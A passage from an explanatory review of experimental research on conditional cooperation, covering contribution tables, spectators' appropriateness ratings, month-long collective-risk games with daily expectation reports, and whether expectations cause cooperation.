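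The criteria matter because a rank correlation has to be higher to be significant when there are fewer rows. At the 1 per cent level, it has to be about 0.56 with 21 rows and about 0.75 with 11. Columbus and Böhm used 11 rows and the older test in their two-person game, so they may have left unclassified some people whom Thöni and Volk would have called conditional cooperators.

The table below compares four studies. In one of them, *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*, the average contribution participants entered rose from 1 token when the others gave nothing to 10 when the others gave everything.

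| Study | Participants | Conditional cooperators | Free riders | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischbacher and colleagues | 44 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Kölle and Quercia | 64 | 72% | 19% | 9% |
| Columbus and Böhm | 1,088 | 57% | 5% | 38% |
| *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games* | 282 | 44% | 25% | 32% |

Columbus and Böhm may have found a low share of free riders partly because of how they paid participants. They recruited from a German online panel and paid only about one in 50 participants for a decision in the table. Each of the Zurich students had a one in four chance that the table would determine her contribution, so generous answers cost her more on average.

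The pattern also appears outside Switzerland and Germany. Herrmann and Thöni (2009), in *Measuring conditional cooperation*, found a similar share of conditional cooperators in Russia, but a different distribution of the other types. The study of 134 Honduran villages, *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, classified 48 per cent of players as conditional cooperators and 9 per cent as free riders. However, it classified players by how they responded to each other over several rounds rather than by a contribution table. Some may have responded to keep the others cooperating, a selfish motive that the table excludes.

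Hump-shaped tables are less common but recur across studies. In *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026) estimate that such tables make up about 10 per cent of the total across samples, and cite examples from laboratories in several countries and from a study of forest management in rural Ethiopia. They suggest that this behaviour makes sense when a group needs only a certain amount of effort and any more is wasted, as in a hunt that may succeed once enough people take part.

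To test this idea, Otsubo and colleagues simulated populations in which more successful strategies spread. In groups of 12 with a fairly sharp threshold, 56 per cent of the population ended up using the hump-shaped strategy and 23 per cent always cooperated. When the hump-shaped strategy was unavailable, defectors took over in groups of nine or more. A group in which everyone uses the hump-shaped strategy never passes the threshold, but one unconditional cooperator is enough to get it past, so a player can do better by always cooperating.

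The simulation shows that such behaviour could survive, but it doesn't show that this is why people fill in the table this way. The pot in these experiments has no threshold, so if this were the reason, the players would have to be applying a habit from other situations.

### Could conditional cooperators be confused?

*Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew et al., 2016) proposes that the types differ in how well they understand the game, not in how much they care about others. When people in the study played with computers, the researchers found the same types as in games between people. A player whose companions are computers has nobody to treat fairly or disappoint, so she has no obvious social reason to match their contributions. If playing with computers removes all social motives, confusion could explain much of what the table measures.

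In the Zurich game, when the other players give everything, a player earns 32 tokens if she also gives everything and 44 if she keeps her tokens. She could misread the table by comparing the 32 tokens with the 20 she earns when nobody gives anything. From that comparison, she may conclude that she earns more by contributing when others do.

Players in these experiments were probably not completely confused about the game. Fischbacher and colleagues' students all answered ten questions about it correctly before they began. Kölle and Quercia had their players work out what they would earn by contributing 0, 10 or 20 tokens if the other three contributed 30 in total. The correct answers are 35, 30 and 25, so players could see that contributing reduced their earnings. However, someone could get these three sums right without realising that contributing reduces their earnings however much the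 others contribute.

People may also treat computers as they would treat other people, out of habit. Otsubo and colleagues note that conditional cooperation works well in repeated interactions between two people, which are common in everyday life, and that people may bring it into the laboratory as a rule of thumb. Using it against a computer would be a mistake, but we could learn from it something about how the player deals with people.

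A more direct test is to change the payoffs so that matching the other players' contributions benefits the group at some contribution levels but not at the rest. Most people who closely matched the others in the standard game did so in these games only when the group benefited. Someone who merely copied the number in the row would have matched it at every level. This is good evidence that many of the strongest conditional cooperators understand what they are doing. It is weaker evidence about people whose entries rise only loosely with the others' contributions, and this group may well include more confused players.

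### Table entries and ordinary choices

If the table measures how a player responds to others' cooperation, it should predict what she does when she has to rely on her own expectations. Columbus and Böhm checked this by looking up each player's entry for the transfer she had predicted. For example, if she predicted that her partner would transfer between €2 and €5, they rounded the midpoint, €3.50, to €4 and looked up her entry for that amount.

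This method predicted an average transfer of €4.72, but players transferred €5.94. Columbus and Böhm thus replicated a difference that earlier researchers had found in a public goods game. Free riders behaved as their tables predicted. The gap came from conditional cooperators, and from unclassified players who behaved much like them, when they expected a partner to transfer between €2 and €5. Many of them transferred half their money anyway. Conditional cooperators who expected more than €5 behaved about as their tables predicted.

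Columbus and Böhm attribute the gap to the shift described earlier, from a norm of giving half to one of matching the partner. If they are right, the table understates how cooperative pessimists are, and researchers cannot assume that an entry shows what the player would do if she merely expected that transfer.

Errors in measuring expectations could produce part of this gap. The predicted intervals were wide, so some players whom Columbus and Böhm recorded as pessimists may have expected more. But similar errors should have made optimists look less generous than their tables, which did not happen. The order of the tasks is a better alternative explanation. Players always made the ordinary choice before filling in the table, so they might have become more selfish or thought harder about the game in between.

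### Is matching the right thing to do?

Kölle and Quercia wanted to know whether people also think conditional cooperation is right. Their 64 players, students at the University of Cologne, first filled in a contribution table. Each then joined a new group and made one contribution without knowing what the others would give.

The 179 spectators came from the same pool of students. Kölle and Quercia asked 93 of them about the table. These spectators rated every contribution from 0 to 20 tokens in five cases, in which the others gave an average of 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 tokens. The other 86 rated the contributions of someone who did not know what the others gave. The average ratings, from −1 to 1, include the following.

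| Others' average contribution | Giving nothing | Giving the same as the others | Giving all 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.78 | −0.54 |
| 5 | −0.66 | 0.86 | −0.51 |
| 10 | −0.83 | 0.89 | −0.42 |
| 15 | −0.88 | 0.89 | −0.10 |
| 20 | −0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Unknown | −0.79 | – | 0.69 |

When spectators knew what the others gave, they rated matching that amount as the most appropriate choice in all five cases. They found even giving nothing acceptable if the others gave nothing. Spectators tolerated only small shortfalls. If the others gave 10 tokens, they rated giving 9 at 0.15 and giving 8 at −0.04, which is slightly inappropriate.

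They also disapproved of giving much more than the others, though less strongly. If the others gave 10 tokens, they still rated giving 12 as appropriate, but rated giving 20 at −0.42, about the same as giving 5 or 6. Kölle and Quercia suggest that people think it is wrong to let others exploit your generosity, or that they resent someone who makes the rest look bad. They relate this disapproval to experiments in which some players punish those who contribute more than they do.

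However, the spectators earned money if they chose the most common rating, and each case named a number. If the others gave 10 tokens, spectators trying to match each other's ratings could easily agree to rate 10 highest. This may have made the peak at exact matching sharper than the underlying norm. It probably doesn't explain why ratings fell more steeply below that number than above it, since spectators who used the number only to coordinate would have no reason to treat the two directions differently.

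Spectators also expected the average player to give exactly as much as the others in 62 per cent of cases, less in 33 per cent and more in only 5 per cent.

These predictions were too optimistic. When the others gave 20 tokens, about half of the spectators predicted that players would give 20 on average. But 19 per cent of the players never gave anything, so the average was at most about 16. Perhaps these spectators thought about what a typical player would do and forgot that free riders would lower the average.

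### The gap between "ought" and "will"

When nobody knew what the others would give, however, spectators thought it most appropriate to give all 20 tokens, but predicted an average of only 10.31. The players gave an average of 9.59. About 40 per cent of spectators predicted exactly 10 tokens, and the rest were evenly divided between higher and lower predictions.

Contributions varied widely around the average. Of the 64 players, 22 per cent gave nothing, 13 per cent gave half their tokens and 25 per cent gave everything. Spectators who predicted 10 tokens were almost right about the average, but few players gave that amount.

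The gap between what people ought to do and what others expect them to do also depends on which standard we use. Only 42 per cent of spectators considered it at all appropriate to give 9 tokens, compared with 77 per cent for 10 tokens and 87 per cent for all 20. Giving half therefore seems to be roughly the minimum that most people accept, while giving everything is the ideal. Spectators expected the average player to give about half, which meets the minimum but falls well short of the ideal.

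The ideal can also differ between games. Columbus and Böhm's raters considered it most appropriate to transfer half when the partner's transfer was unknown. In their game, the transfer is doubled and goes entirely to the partner, so people may see the decision as sharing money. In the public goods game, contributors get back part of the proceeds, so giving everything may seem more like doing one's share. This explanation is a guess, because the two experiments also differed in other ways.

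A sample of 64 is large enough to show that players fell well short of the ideal. Given how much their contributions varied, the average in the wider student population was probably between about 8 and 11 tokens. The share of conditional cooperators is less certain, since the observed 72 per cent is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 61 to 83 per cent. The share was higher than in Zurich, which may reflect the newer criteria or the lower cost of contributing (0.5 instead of 0.6 tokens), as well as chance.

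### Does appropriateness predict what players do?

Kölle and Quercia then tested whether players tended to choose the contributions that spectators considered appropriate. They used the norm-following model from the previous section, but allowed for some randomness. The model makes the probability of each possible contribution proportional to

exp(*a* × own earnings + *b* × appropriateness rating).

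The weights *a* and *b* measure how strongly earnings and appropriateness influence choices. Kölle and Quercia estimated them separately for the table and for the ordinary decision.

For the table, the weight on earnings (*a*) was 0.379 and the weight on the rating (*b*) was 2.539, both clearly different from zero. If the others give 10 tokens, a player who also gives 10 earns 5 tokens less than if she gave nothing, but her choice is rated 1.72 points higher. The model predicts that players are then about 12 times as likely to give 10 as to give nothing. A model based only on earnings predicts that they are about twice as likely to give nothing as to give 10, and it fits the choices much worse.

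Even so, the better model doesn't describe individual players very well. Because 19 per cent gave nothing in every row, the ratio of players who gave exactly 10 to those who gave nothing could have been at most about four to one. The model assigns the same weights to everyone, so it describes an average of people who care about the norm and people who don't.

For the ordinary decision, *a* was 0.013 and *b* was −0.053, neither distinguishable from zero. The model predicted the 64 choices hardly better than assuming that all 21 possible contributions were equally likely. Kölle and Quercia conclude that normative expectations predict average behaviour when they agree with empirical expectations, but not when the two diverge. In their view, players didn't follow the norm of full contribution because they didn't expect others to follow it, as Bicchieri's theory implies.

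The result fits that theory, but the test was not very powerful. In the table, the most appropriate contribution changes from row to row while the cost of each token stays the same, so the influence of money is fairly easy to separate from that of the norm. In the ordinary decision, everyone faces the same ratings, and each additional token lowers earnings and almost always raises the rating, so the two influences are hard to separate. Each player also made this decision only once.

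The estimate of *b* was therefore very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −2.7 to 2.6. This interval just includes the 2.54 from the table, so players may have cared about appropriateness as much in the ordinary decision as in the table.

If we apply the weights from the table to the ratings for the ordinary decision, the model predicts an average contribution of about 10.7 tokens, not far from the actual 9.59. But it predicts that about 4 per cent of players give nothing and another 4 per cent give everything, when 22 and 25 per cent did. The average is compatible with an unchanged concern for the norm, but contributions varied much more between players than the model predicts. Kölle and Quercia got a better fit by letting *b* vary between players, but they could not tell whether players differed in what they thought others approved of or in how much they cared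 about it, because the ratings came from spectators.

### When the others contribute unequal amounts

A contribution table with a row for "10 tokens on average" does not show players whether everyone gave 10 or some gave nothing and others nearly everything. In *Variance, norms and cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied how much this matters by asking 120 participants at Shandong University in China what they would give if the other three group members gave 10, 10 and 10 tokens; 5, 8 and 17; or 0, 11 and 19. Each contributed token paid 0.5 tokens to every member, as in Kölle and Quercia's game.

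The same participants then predicted what people in the experiment would give on average in each case, and rated how appropriate different contributions were. Wang and colleagues classed the 42.5 per cent who gave nothing in all three cases as free riders, and everyone else as cooperators.

| | 10, 10, 10 | 5, 8, 17 | 0, 11, 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 5.23 | 4.21 | 3.35 |
| Average prediction | 7.22 | 5.88 | 4.24 |
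| Cooperators' rating of giving 10 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Free riders' rating of giving 10 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Cooperators' rating of giving nothing | −0.61 | −0.57 | −0.08 |
| Free riders' rating of giving nothing | −0.19 | −0.21 | 0.15 |

Participants contributed less, and expected less of other people, when the others' contributions were more unequal but averaged the same. *New insights into conditional cooperation and punishment from a strategy method experiment* (Cheung, 2014) had also found that players gave the most when the others all gave the same amount.

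Participants held the same normative standard in all three cases, but less strongly in some. They considered giving 10 tokens the most appropriate of the five amounts they rated, but approved of it less strongly when contributions were unequal. They also objected less to giving nothing if one of the others had given nothing.

Free riders largely agreed with cooperators about the most appropriate amount to give, although they were more lenient towards people who gave nothing. The two groups differed more in their predictions. When the others gave 10 tokens each, free riders predicted an average contribution of 5.67 and cooperators 8.36. Cooperators' predictions were close to their own contributions, so they may have assumed that other people were like them.

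Wang and colleagues suspect that people pay special attention to the least generous member. Fehr and Schmidt's theory of inequality aversion goes further and predicts that nobody in this game gives more than the lowest contributor, which would mean at most 5 tokens in the second case and none in the third. But the cooperators gave 7.32 and 5.83 tokens on average. A low contributor evidently led others to give less, but not as little as he did. The experiment cannot separate the low contributor's influence from that of inequality in general, because the lowest contribution fell whenever inequality rose.

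Wang and colleagues tested whether unequal contributions reduced cooperation by lowering expectations. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a third variable. They estimated that about 19 per cent of the effect on contributions passed through empirical expectations and 5 per cent through normative expectations, but neither share was distinguishable from zero. They caution that they would need a much larger sample to settle the question.

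The kind of prediction participants made may also explain the result. They already knew what the other three members of their group had given, so they predicted what other people would do in the same position. That prediction matters to someone who wants to match others only if enough people do the same, but not to someone who simply wants to match what the other three gave.

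## What did month-long experiments that asked both questions every day find?

A contribution table shows how people respond to what others do, but not to what others think people should do. Szekely and colleagues studied both in a collective-risk game with 28 daily rounds. Players reported their empirical and normative expectations in every round, and in eight rounds they also stated what they would contribute under different combinations of the two.

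The 286 players lived in Spain and took part in 2018. They played in new groups of six every day, and each group had to raise 300 of its 600 points or risk losing the rest. Some players faced a 90 per cent risk of loss for 14 rounds and then a 60 per cent risk, while the others faced the 60 per cent risk first.

Vriens and colleagues repeated the experiment in June 2020 with 293 new people from the same pool of volunteers, to find out whether the pandemic had made people more cooperative. The new players were younger (24 years old on average, compared with 30), and more of them were students (83 per cent, compared with 50) or had taken part in experiments before. We therefore cannot attribute differences between the two years to the pandemic alone, but results that held in both years are more credible because the players and circumstances differed.

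### When giving 50 points pays

Even a selfish player can gain by contributing in this game, so a link between expectations and contributions does not necessarily indicate a norm. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* (Gavrilets, Tverskoi and colleagues, 2024) describes the game's equilibria, the combinations of contributions at which no player could earn more on average by changing only her own contribution.

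In one equilibrium nobody contributes, because a single player cannot raise 300 points from her endowment of 100. In another, everyone gives 50 and keeps 50. Giving nothing would leave a player with 10 points on average at the high risk or 40 at the low risk, and giving more than 50 would be a waste.

There are also many unequal equilibria, in which contributions add up to exactly 300. At the high risk, for example, three players could give 80 points and three could give 20. Those who give 80 keep only 20, but that is more than the 10 they would keep on average if they gave nothing. At the low risk they would rather give nothing, since a selfish player would then give at most 60 points to reach the target.

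If the risk is above 50 per cent, players earn more on average when everyone gives 50 than when nobody gives anything. But if the others give too little, a player who gives 50 can expect to earn less than if she had given nothing. Suppose she is choosing between 50 and nothing, and is sure that the others will not reach the target of 300 without her. At the high risk, giving 50 earns her more on average if she thinks it has more than a one in nine chance of getting the group to the target. At the low risk, that chance must be more than two in three.

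In 2018, 75 per cent of groups reached the target when the risk was high and 48 per cent when it was low. At the low risk, a player who always gave 50 and had average luck with her groups would have earned about 34 points per round, while someone who gave nothing would have earned at least 40. If players predicted their chances correctly, selfishness can therefore explain many of the contributions at the high risk, but not those at the low risk.

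A norm could have led people to contribute at the low risk, but so could caution, since giving 50 made a player much less likely to end up with nothing. Players may also have been slightly optimistic, since they expected the others to give about 50 points on average and the actual average was 48. That error is small, but if five people give 48 points each and the sixth gives 50, the group is 10 points short.

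Whether such coordination counts as following a norm depends partly on how a norm is defined. Some popular accounts treat norms as equilibria of coordination games, or as cooperative equilibria of games like the prisoner's dilemma, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* notes. Bicchieri's account also requires players to believe that others consider contributing an obligation.

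### Expectations and daily contributions

Szekely and colleagues pooled 7,433 daily decisions from 2018 and estimated that contributions were 0.59 points higher for each additional point of empirical expectation and 0.52 points higher for each additional point of normative expectation. By these estimates, someone who answers 50 to both questions contributes about 48 points, and someone who answers 40 to both contributes about 37. The two expectations explained 22 per cent of the variation in contributions.

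When the researchers added personal normative beliefs to the model, the coefficient for empirical expectations fell to 0.48 and the one for normative expectations fell to 0.21. Among people with the same view of what one ought to give, normative expectations predicted contributions less than half as strongly as the earlier estimate had suggested.

This drop has two possible explanations. Players may have assumed that others shared their opinions, in which case the original 0.52 mostly reflected their own views. Or they may have adopted the opinions they thought others held, in which case the lower figure understates how much those opinions influenced them. We cannot tell from the regression which is right.

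In 2020, the coefficient for normative expectations fell even further once Vriens and colleagues took personal views into account, to 0.08, which was not distinguishable from zero (95 per cent confidence interval −0.06 to 0.21). Both years' estimates are imprecise, and the gap between them could easily be due to chance, so the 2020 result is not clear evidence of a failed replication. An average that gives more weight to the more precise estimate is about 0.13, so normative expectations probably add a little to what personal views already predict.

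The pooled estimates also mix two comparisons. Optimistic people may contribute more than pessimistic people, and the same person may contribute more on days when she is more optimistic than usual. Gavrilets and colleagues later fitted a model to each player's data separately and found that personal normative beliefs had the most weight in players' decisions.

Personality, attitudes to risk, concern for others and background characteristics such as age explained only another 4 per cent of the variation in 2018. Szekely and colleagues conclude that expectations influence cooperation more than dispositions do. But the comparison favours expectations, because players stated them every day, right before or after contributing and on the same 0-to-100 scale, whereas they filled in the personality questionnaires once, before the first round.

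### Four hypothetical situations

To separate the two expectations, the researchers described four situations. In each, most of the group contributed either at least 50 points or less than 50, and most thought everyone should contribute either at least 50 or less than 50. Players stated what they would give in each situation, and the researchers paid them for the answer that applied to their group. The average answers were as follows.

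| Most others contribute | Most others think one should contribute | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 50 | Less than 50 | 33.9 | 31 |
| At least 50 | Less than 50 | 43.6 | 42 |
| Less than 50 | At least 50 | 48.7 | 49 |
| At least 50 | At least 50 | 51.7 | 49 |

In 2018, players gave an average of 11.5 points more when the others thought one should give 50, and 6.3 points more when the others contributed a lot rather than a little. The effect of the others' opinions was larger when they contributed little (14.8 points) than when they contributed a lot (8.2 points). The effect of their contributions was likewise larger when they did not think one should give 50 (9.7 points) than when they did (3.0 points).

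If the two effects added up, players would have given an average of 58.4 points in the last situation (33.9 + 9.7 + 14.8), but they gave 51.7. The gap was larger in 2020, when the sum would have been 60 and players gave 49. Once most others thought that one should give at least 50, whether most others actually gave that much made no difference to the average.

The target probably explains much of this. If everyone gives 50 points, the group reaches 300 and anything more is wasted, so even players with high expectations of both kinds have little reason to give more than 50. If the others give too little, some players may give more to make up for it.

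The results do not fit a strict reading of Bicchieri's theory, in which a player follows the norm only if she has both expectations. On that reading, raising only one expectation from the first situation should change nothing, and raising both should change a lot. Instead, raising either one increased contributions considerably, and raising both increased them by less than the sum of the two separate effects. A looser reading is still possible, because players differ in how many others must comply before they will. Even if most people give less than 50, a few may give more, and that may be enough for some players.

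The descriptions were also so vague that the others' opinions could affect what players imagined them giving. "Less than 50" could mean 45 points or none. A player who hears that most people think one should give 50 may imagine the others giving just under that. If the other five give 45 each, she can reach the target by giving 75, which is worth doing at the high risk. If they give 5 each, she cannot reach it at all. Part of the 14.8-point effect could therefore come from hope of reaching the target rather than a sense of obligation.

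The 8.2-point effect is better evidence that opinions matter in themselves. Most of the others gave at least 50 points in both of the cases compared, so the target was probably reachable whatever their opinions were.

Szekely and colleagues present these results as evidence that expectations cause contributions. The experiment shows that players respond to the conditions described. But a player can respond to the statement that most others contribute at least 50 without believing it, whereas in the daily game she acts on her own uncertain belief. Seeing all four situations may also have suggested that their answers ought to differ. Gavrilets and colleagues add that such answers capture preferences at one moment, and that what people do and see over many rounds can change those preferences. Experiments that change what players actually believe test the causal claim more directly.

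### Five types of player

Szekely and colleagues then calculated two numbers for each player: how much more she gave when others contributed a lot, and how much more she gave when others thought people should. They grouped players with similar numbers using *k*-means clustering and identified five types. The same types appeared in 2020.

| Type | How they respond | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
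| Unconditional | Hardly respond to either expectation | 37.0% | 32.2% |
| Threshold-driven | Give less if others give more | 26.5% | 33.0% |
| Normative cooperators | Give more mainly if others think one should | 14.1% | 12.2% |
| Empirical cooperators | Give more mainly if others do | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| Social norm followers | Give more in response to either expectation, to a similar extent | 10.9% | 13.5% |

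People who always give the same positive amount are very rare in public goods games, but here these unconditional players were one of the two largest groups. In 2020 they gave about 50 points in every situation. An equal share of the target is an obvious amount to settle on, and sticking to it makes sense if enough others do the same.

The threshold-driven players were not free riders either. In 2020, if most others thought one should give at least 50, they gave about 60 points when the others gave little and about 8 points fewer when the others gave a lot. This is reasonable in a game with a target, because if the other five give 55 points each, the sixth needs to add only 25. A player who gives less as others give more may just be avoiding waste, though by the logic of a public goods game she seems to be exploiting them.

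Normative cooperators behaved similarly. When the others gave little, these players gave about 8 points if the others did not think one should give 50, and about 63 if they did. But if the others thought one should give 50 and also began to give at least that much, the normative cooperators reduced their contributions to about 51. A player who only wanted to do her duty would have had no reason to give 63. Either these players were trying to reach the target by making up for what the others didn't give, or they felt obliged to give more than an equal share when others gave less.

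Most players responded to the others' opinions to some extent. In 2018, 77 per cent of players gave more when others thought they should, if any increase of more than one point counts. In 2020, even the unconditional players gave about 4 points more.

The label "social norm followers" is a little misleading because the two numbers used to classify players are averages. Suppose one player gives nothing when both expectations are low, 25 points when only one is high, and 50 when both are high. Raising either expectation adds 25 points to her contribution. Another player gives 50 points when both expectations are high and nothing otherwise. For him, raising one expectation adds nothing if the other is low and 50 points if the other is high, which also averages 25. The algorithm cannot distinguish between these players, although only the second needs both expectations to be high before he follows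 the norm.

It is also unclear how distinct the types are, because the algorithm sorts people into groups even if their responses vary smoothly. The similar shares in 2018 and 2020 suggest that responses were distributed similarly in both years, but we would see that whether or not there were five separate types.

### Risk and the strength of norms

The 2018 experiment also tested the theory of tight and loose cultures, according to which societies that often face threats such as disease or war develop stronger norms and tolerate fewer violations. Szekely and colleagues measured the strength of a group's norm as

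consistency × accuracy × specificity.

Consistency is how closely the members' expectations agree with each other. Accuracy is how well these expectations match the others' contributions and personal normative beliefs. Specificity is how narrow a range of contributions members have in mind. The real groups had an average score of 0.80 at high risk and 0.72 at low risk, compared with 0.42 for simulated players who answered at random.

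The table below shows the results for each half of the experiment. The averages for expectations and norm strength are estimates from the analysis by Vriens and colleagues.

| | Groups reaching target, 2018 | Groups reaching target, 2020 | Empirical expectation, 2018 | Empirical expectation, 2020 | Norm strength, 2018 | Norm strength, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, rounds 1–14 | 49% | 62% | 49.6 | 51.0 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
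| then high risk, rounds 15–28 | 67% | 81% | 51.6 | 51.7 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| High risk, rounds 1–14 | 82% | 78% | 53.2 | 52.8 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| then low risk, rounds 15–28 | 47% | 31% | 50.2 | 47.8 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

In 2018, norm strength rose a lot when the risk went up but fell only slightly when it went down, probably because players also learned what to expect from each other over time. If the effects of risk and practice are additive, the higher risk raised the index by about 0.08 in 2018 and 0.09 in 2020, and two weeks of practice raised it by about 0.06 in 2018 and 0.03 in 2020. The link between risk and norm strength therefore held in both years. The pandemic itself made little difference, as the index rose by only 0.015 overall and average expectations did not change significantly.

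A group can score highly without a cooperative norm, for example if its members all give nothing, expect others to give nothing and think nobody ought to give anything. The index also does not show whether anyone contributes *because* of these expectations. Six selfish players who had learned to coordinate on 50 points, and thought it right to do so, would score as highly as six people who felt bound by a norm.

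Agreeing on how much to contribute also doesn't help much if the amount is slightly too low. In 2018, players who faced the high risk in the second half had stronger norms than those who faced it in the first half (0.81 compared with 0.77), but fewer of their groups reached the target (67 per cent compared with 82 per cent). They also expected each other to contribute about 1.6 points less per person.

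Szekely and colleagues report that groups with stronger norms were more likely to reach the target, with an odds ratio of 5.8. This appears to be for a full-point increase on the index, which is far larger than any difference in the table. A rise from 0.72 to 0.80 would multiply the odds of success by only about 1.15, raising the success rate from 48 per cent to about 52. The actual rate at the high risk was 75 per cent, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than norm strength as the index measures it. The obvious explanation is that players gave more (52.2 points on average, compared with 48.0), which they had good financial reasons to do.

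The incentives may also explain why norms were weaker at the "low" risk. That risk, 60 per cent, is close to the 50 per cent at which cooperating and keeping everything pay equally well, so players have good reason to disagree about what to do and to be unsure of each other. At 90 per cent, the case for giving 50 is much clearer. We therefore cannot tell from the experiment whether danger strengthens norms or whether people agree more when the best choice is clearer.

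Testing a much lower risk would help to separate these explanations. If danger matters, norms should be even weaker at a risk of 10 per cent, but if clarity matters, players might readily agree to give nothing. *The Social Norm Mismatch* (Vriens, 2025) describes a preregistered experiment with risks of 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and predicts that behaviour will vary most at 50 per cent. This version of the game has no fixed target, and each contribution reduces the size of the possible loss.

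The known target in the earlier experiments may have mattered a great deal. According to *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, fear of crossing a dangerous threshold makes groups almost certain to cooperate to avoid it, but cooperation collapses if nobody knows exactly where the threshold is, because uncertainty turns the coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma. If players had not known they needed 300 points, they would have had no obvious equal share to expect from each other.

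### Punishment on the last day

The best evidence that players saw contributing as an obligation comes from a punishment stage the day after the last round. Each player could give up points to reduce a randomly chosen participant's earnings by three points for every point spent. Since no rounds remained, players could not gain by punishing others to make them contribute more.

In 2018, players assigned an average of 6.2 punishment points to people who had given less than 50, 2.3 to those who had given exactly 50 and 2.0 to those who had given more. They expected others to punish in much the same way. The results in 2020 were almost identical. The sharp drop in punishment at 50 suggests that players thought people should give an equal share and saw no additional merit in giving more.

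Some of this punishment may have been revenge, because low contributors had cost their groups money. But players also expected harsher punishment for low contributors when the last 14 rounds had been high-risk (7.5 points, versus 6.6 after low-risk rounds). Actual punishment differed by a similar amount, though not quite statistically significantly.

### After the risk changed

Szekely and colleagues predicted that strong norms would make cooperation slow to decline after the risk fell. In 2018, players who moved from low to high risk adjusted immediately. They gave 52.3 points in round 15, about as much as the 51.9 points that players in the other condition had given in round 14, after two weeks at high risk.

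Players who moved from high to low risk adjusted more slowly. They gave 49.3 points in round 15, 2.6 more than the other players had given after two weeks at low risk. Their contributions then fell by about a third of a point per round. At that rate, the difference would have disappeared in about eight days.

The evidence that the two transitions differed was weak. The test of whether one group had adjusted more fully by round 15 had a p-value of 0.051. The two conditions also involved different people and ran in different months, one in June and the other in September, so the season or the mix of players may have contributed to any difference.

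In 2020, Vriens and colleagues ran both conditions at the same time, and the slow decline did not reappear. When the risk fell, contributions dropped at once to 45.2 points, below the 50.0 that players in the other condition had given after two weeks at the low risk. Vriens and colleagues suggest that people may have learned from the pandemic to cooperate only while the risk is high, but they call this speculative and had no data on how players perceived risk.

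Their estimates of average contributions hold expectations and personal views constant, which removes most of the difference between the years. For players who had moved to the low risk, the estimate was 48.4 points in both 2018 and 2020. People with the same beliefs thus gave about the same amount in both years, but in 2020 they expected less of each other after the risk fell.

A small drop in expectations can matter a lot near the target. In 2018, players at this stage expected an average of 50.2 points from each of the others, so a player who trusted her prediction needed to give 49 points to reach 300. In 2020 they expected 47.8, so she needed to give 61, one point more than a selfish player would give at the low risk.

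## Do expectations cause cooperation, or do cooperators simply expect more of others?

In the month-long experiments, players who expected the others to give more also gave more. Their expectations may have caused this, but a player's choice could also shape her expectations, or something else about her could shape both. In that case, convincing people that others cooperate would raise cooperation by less than the correlation suggests, or not at all.

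### Other ways to get the same correlation

People may predict others' behaviour from their own, which psychologists call projection or the false consensus effect. *Behavior, communication, and assumptions about other people's behavior in a commons dilemma* (Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee, 1977) reports an experiment in which cooperators expected more cooperation from the rest of their group than defectors did.

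Projection can be rational. Suppose a player thinks that either 70 or 30 per cent of people cooperate, and finds both equally likely. Her own choice is a small piece of evidence about which is true. If she cooperates, she should put the chance that the higher figure is correct at 70 per cent, and so expect 58 per cent of people to cooperate. If she defects, she should expect 42 per cent. The expectations of cooperators and defectors then differ by 16 percentage points, even though everyone has reasoned correctly and no one's choice was based on an expectation.

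Players may also expect little of others as an excuse for keeping their own tokens, which is one reason Kölle and Quercia questioned spectators. The lying experiment by Bicchieri, Dimant and Sonderegger is good evidence that people distort their beliefs in this way. Some participants knew, when they stated their beliefs, that they would soon have a chance to lie for money. They were more inclined to believe that lying was widespread than participants who did not know. They did not distort their beliefs about whether people disapproved of lying, perhaps because they were comfortable breaking a rule that they thought others were breaking too. If players in social dilemmas are similar, empirical expectations are more vulnerable to this kind of distortion than normative ones.

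Personal norms are another possible explanation. A player who thinks everyone ought to contribute 15 tokens may contribute 15 for that reason, and also assume that most people share her view and act on it. She would then have high empirical and normative expectations, but she would contribute just as much without them.

### How strong is the correlation?

In *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues (2018) combined 34 studies with 4,932 participants and found an average correlation of 0.63 between expecting cooperation and cooperating. Expectations thus statistically account for about 39 per cent of the variation in cooperation. The correlations varied widely between studies, from 0.29 to 0.85. In an earlier meta-analysis, Balliet and Van Lange found that the link between trust and cooperation was about as strong in one-shot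 games as in repeated ones.

Pletzer and colleagues were mainly interested in social value orientation, the weight people give to other people's outcomes. Researchers measure it by asking people to choose among options such as 500 points each; 560 for oneself and 300 for the other person; or 490 for oneself and 90 for the other. People who mostly choose the equal split are called "prosocials", and the rest "proselfs". Prosocials cooperated more and expected more cooperation from others. Pletzer and colleagues estimated that expectations accounted for just over a third of the effect of people's values on their cooperation.

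That estimate assumes that expectations influence choices and not the reverse, but the same data fit the opposite order very well. If people's values shaped their choices, and their choices alone shaped their expectations, the correlation between values and expectations should equal the product of the other two correlations, 0.317 × 0.626, or 0.198, which is close to the actual 0.207. This doesn't prove that choices come first, because other combinations of influences would produce the same three correlations. But the correlations give no reason to prefer the order Pletzer and colleagues assumed.

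Balliet and Van Lange's main argument that expectations cause cooperation concerns timing. If people formed expectations to fit their choices, the correlation between the two should be stronger when researchers ask about expectations after the choice. Balliet and Van Lange found no difference between asking before and asking after across 104 studies. This is decent evidence against the idea that people invent expectations afterward to excuse their choices, but weaker evidence against projection, because a player who has read the instructions may have made up her mind before anyone asks what she expects.

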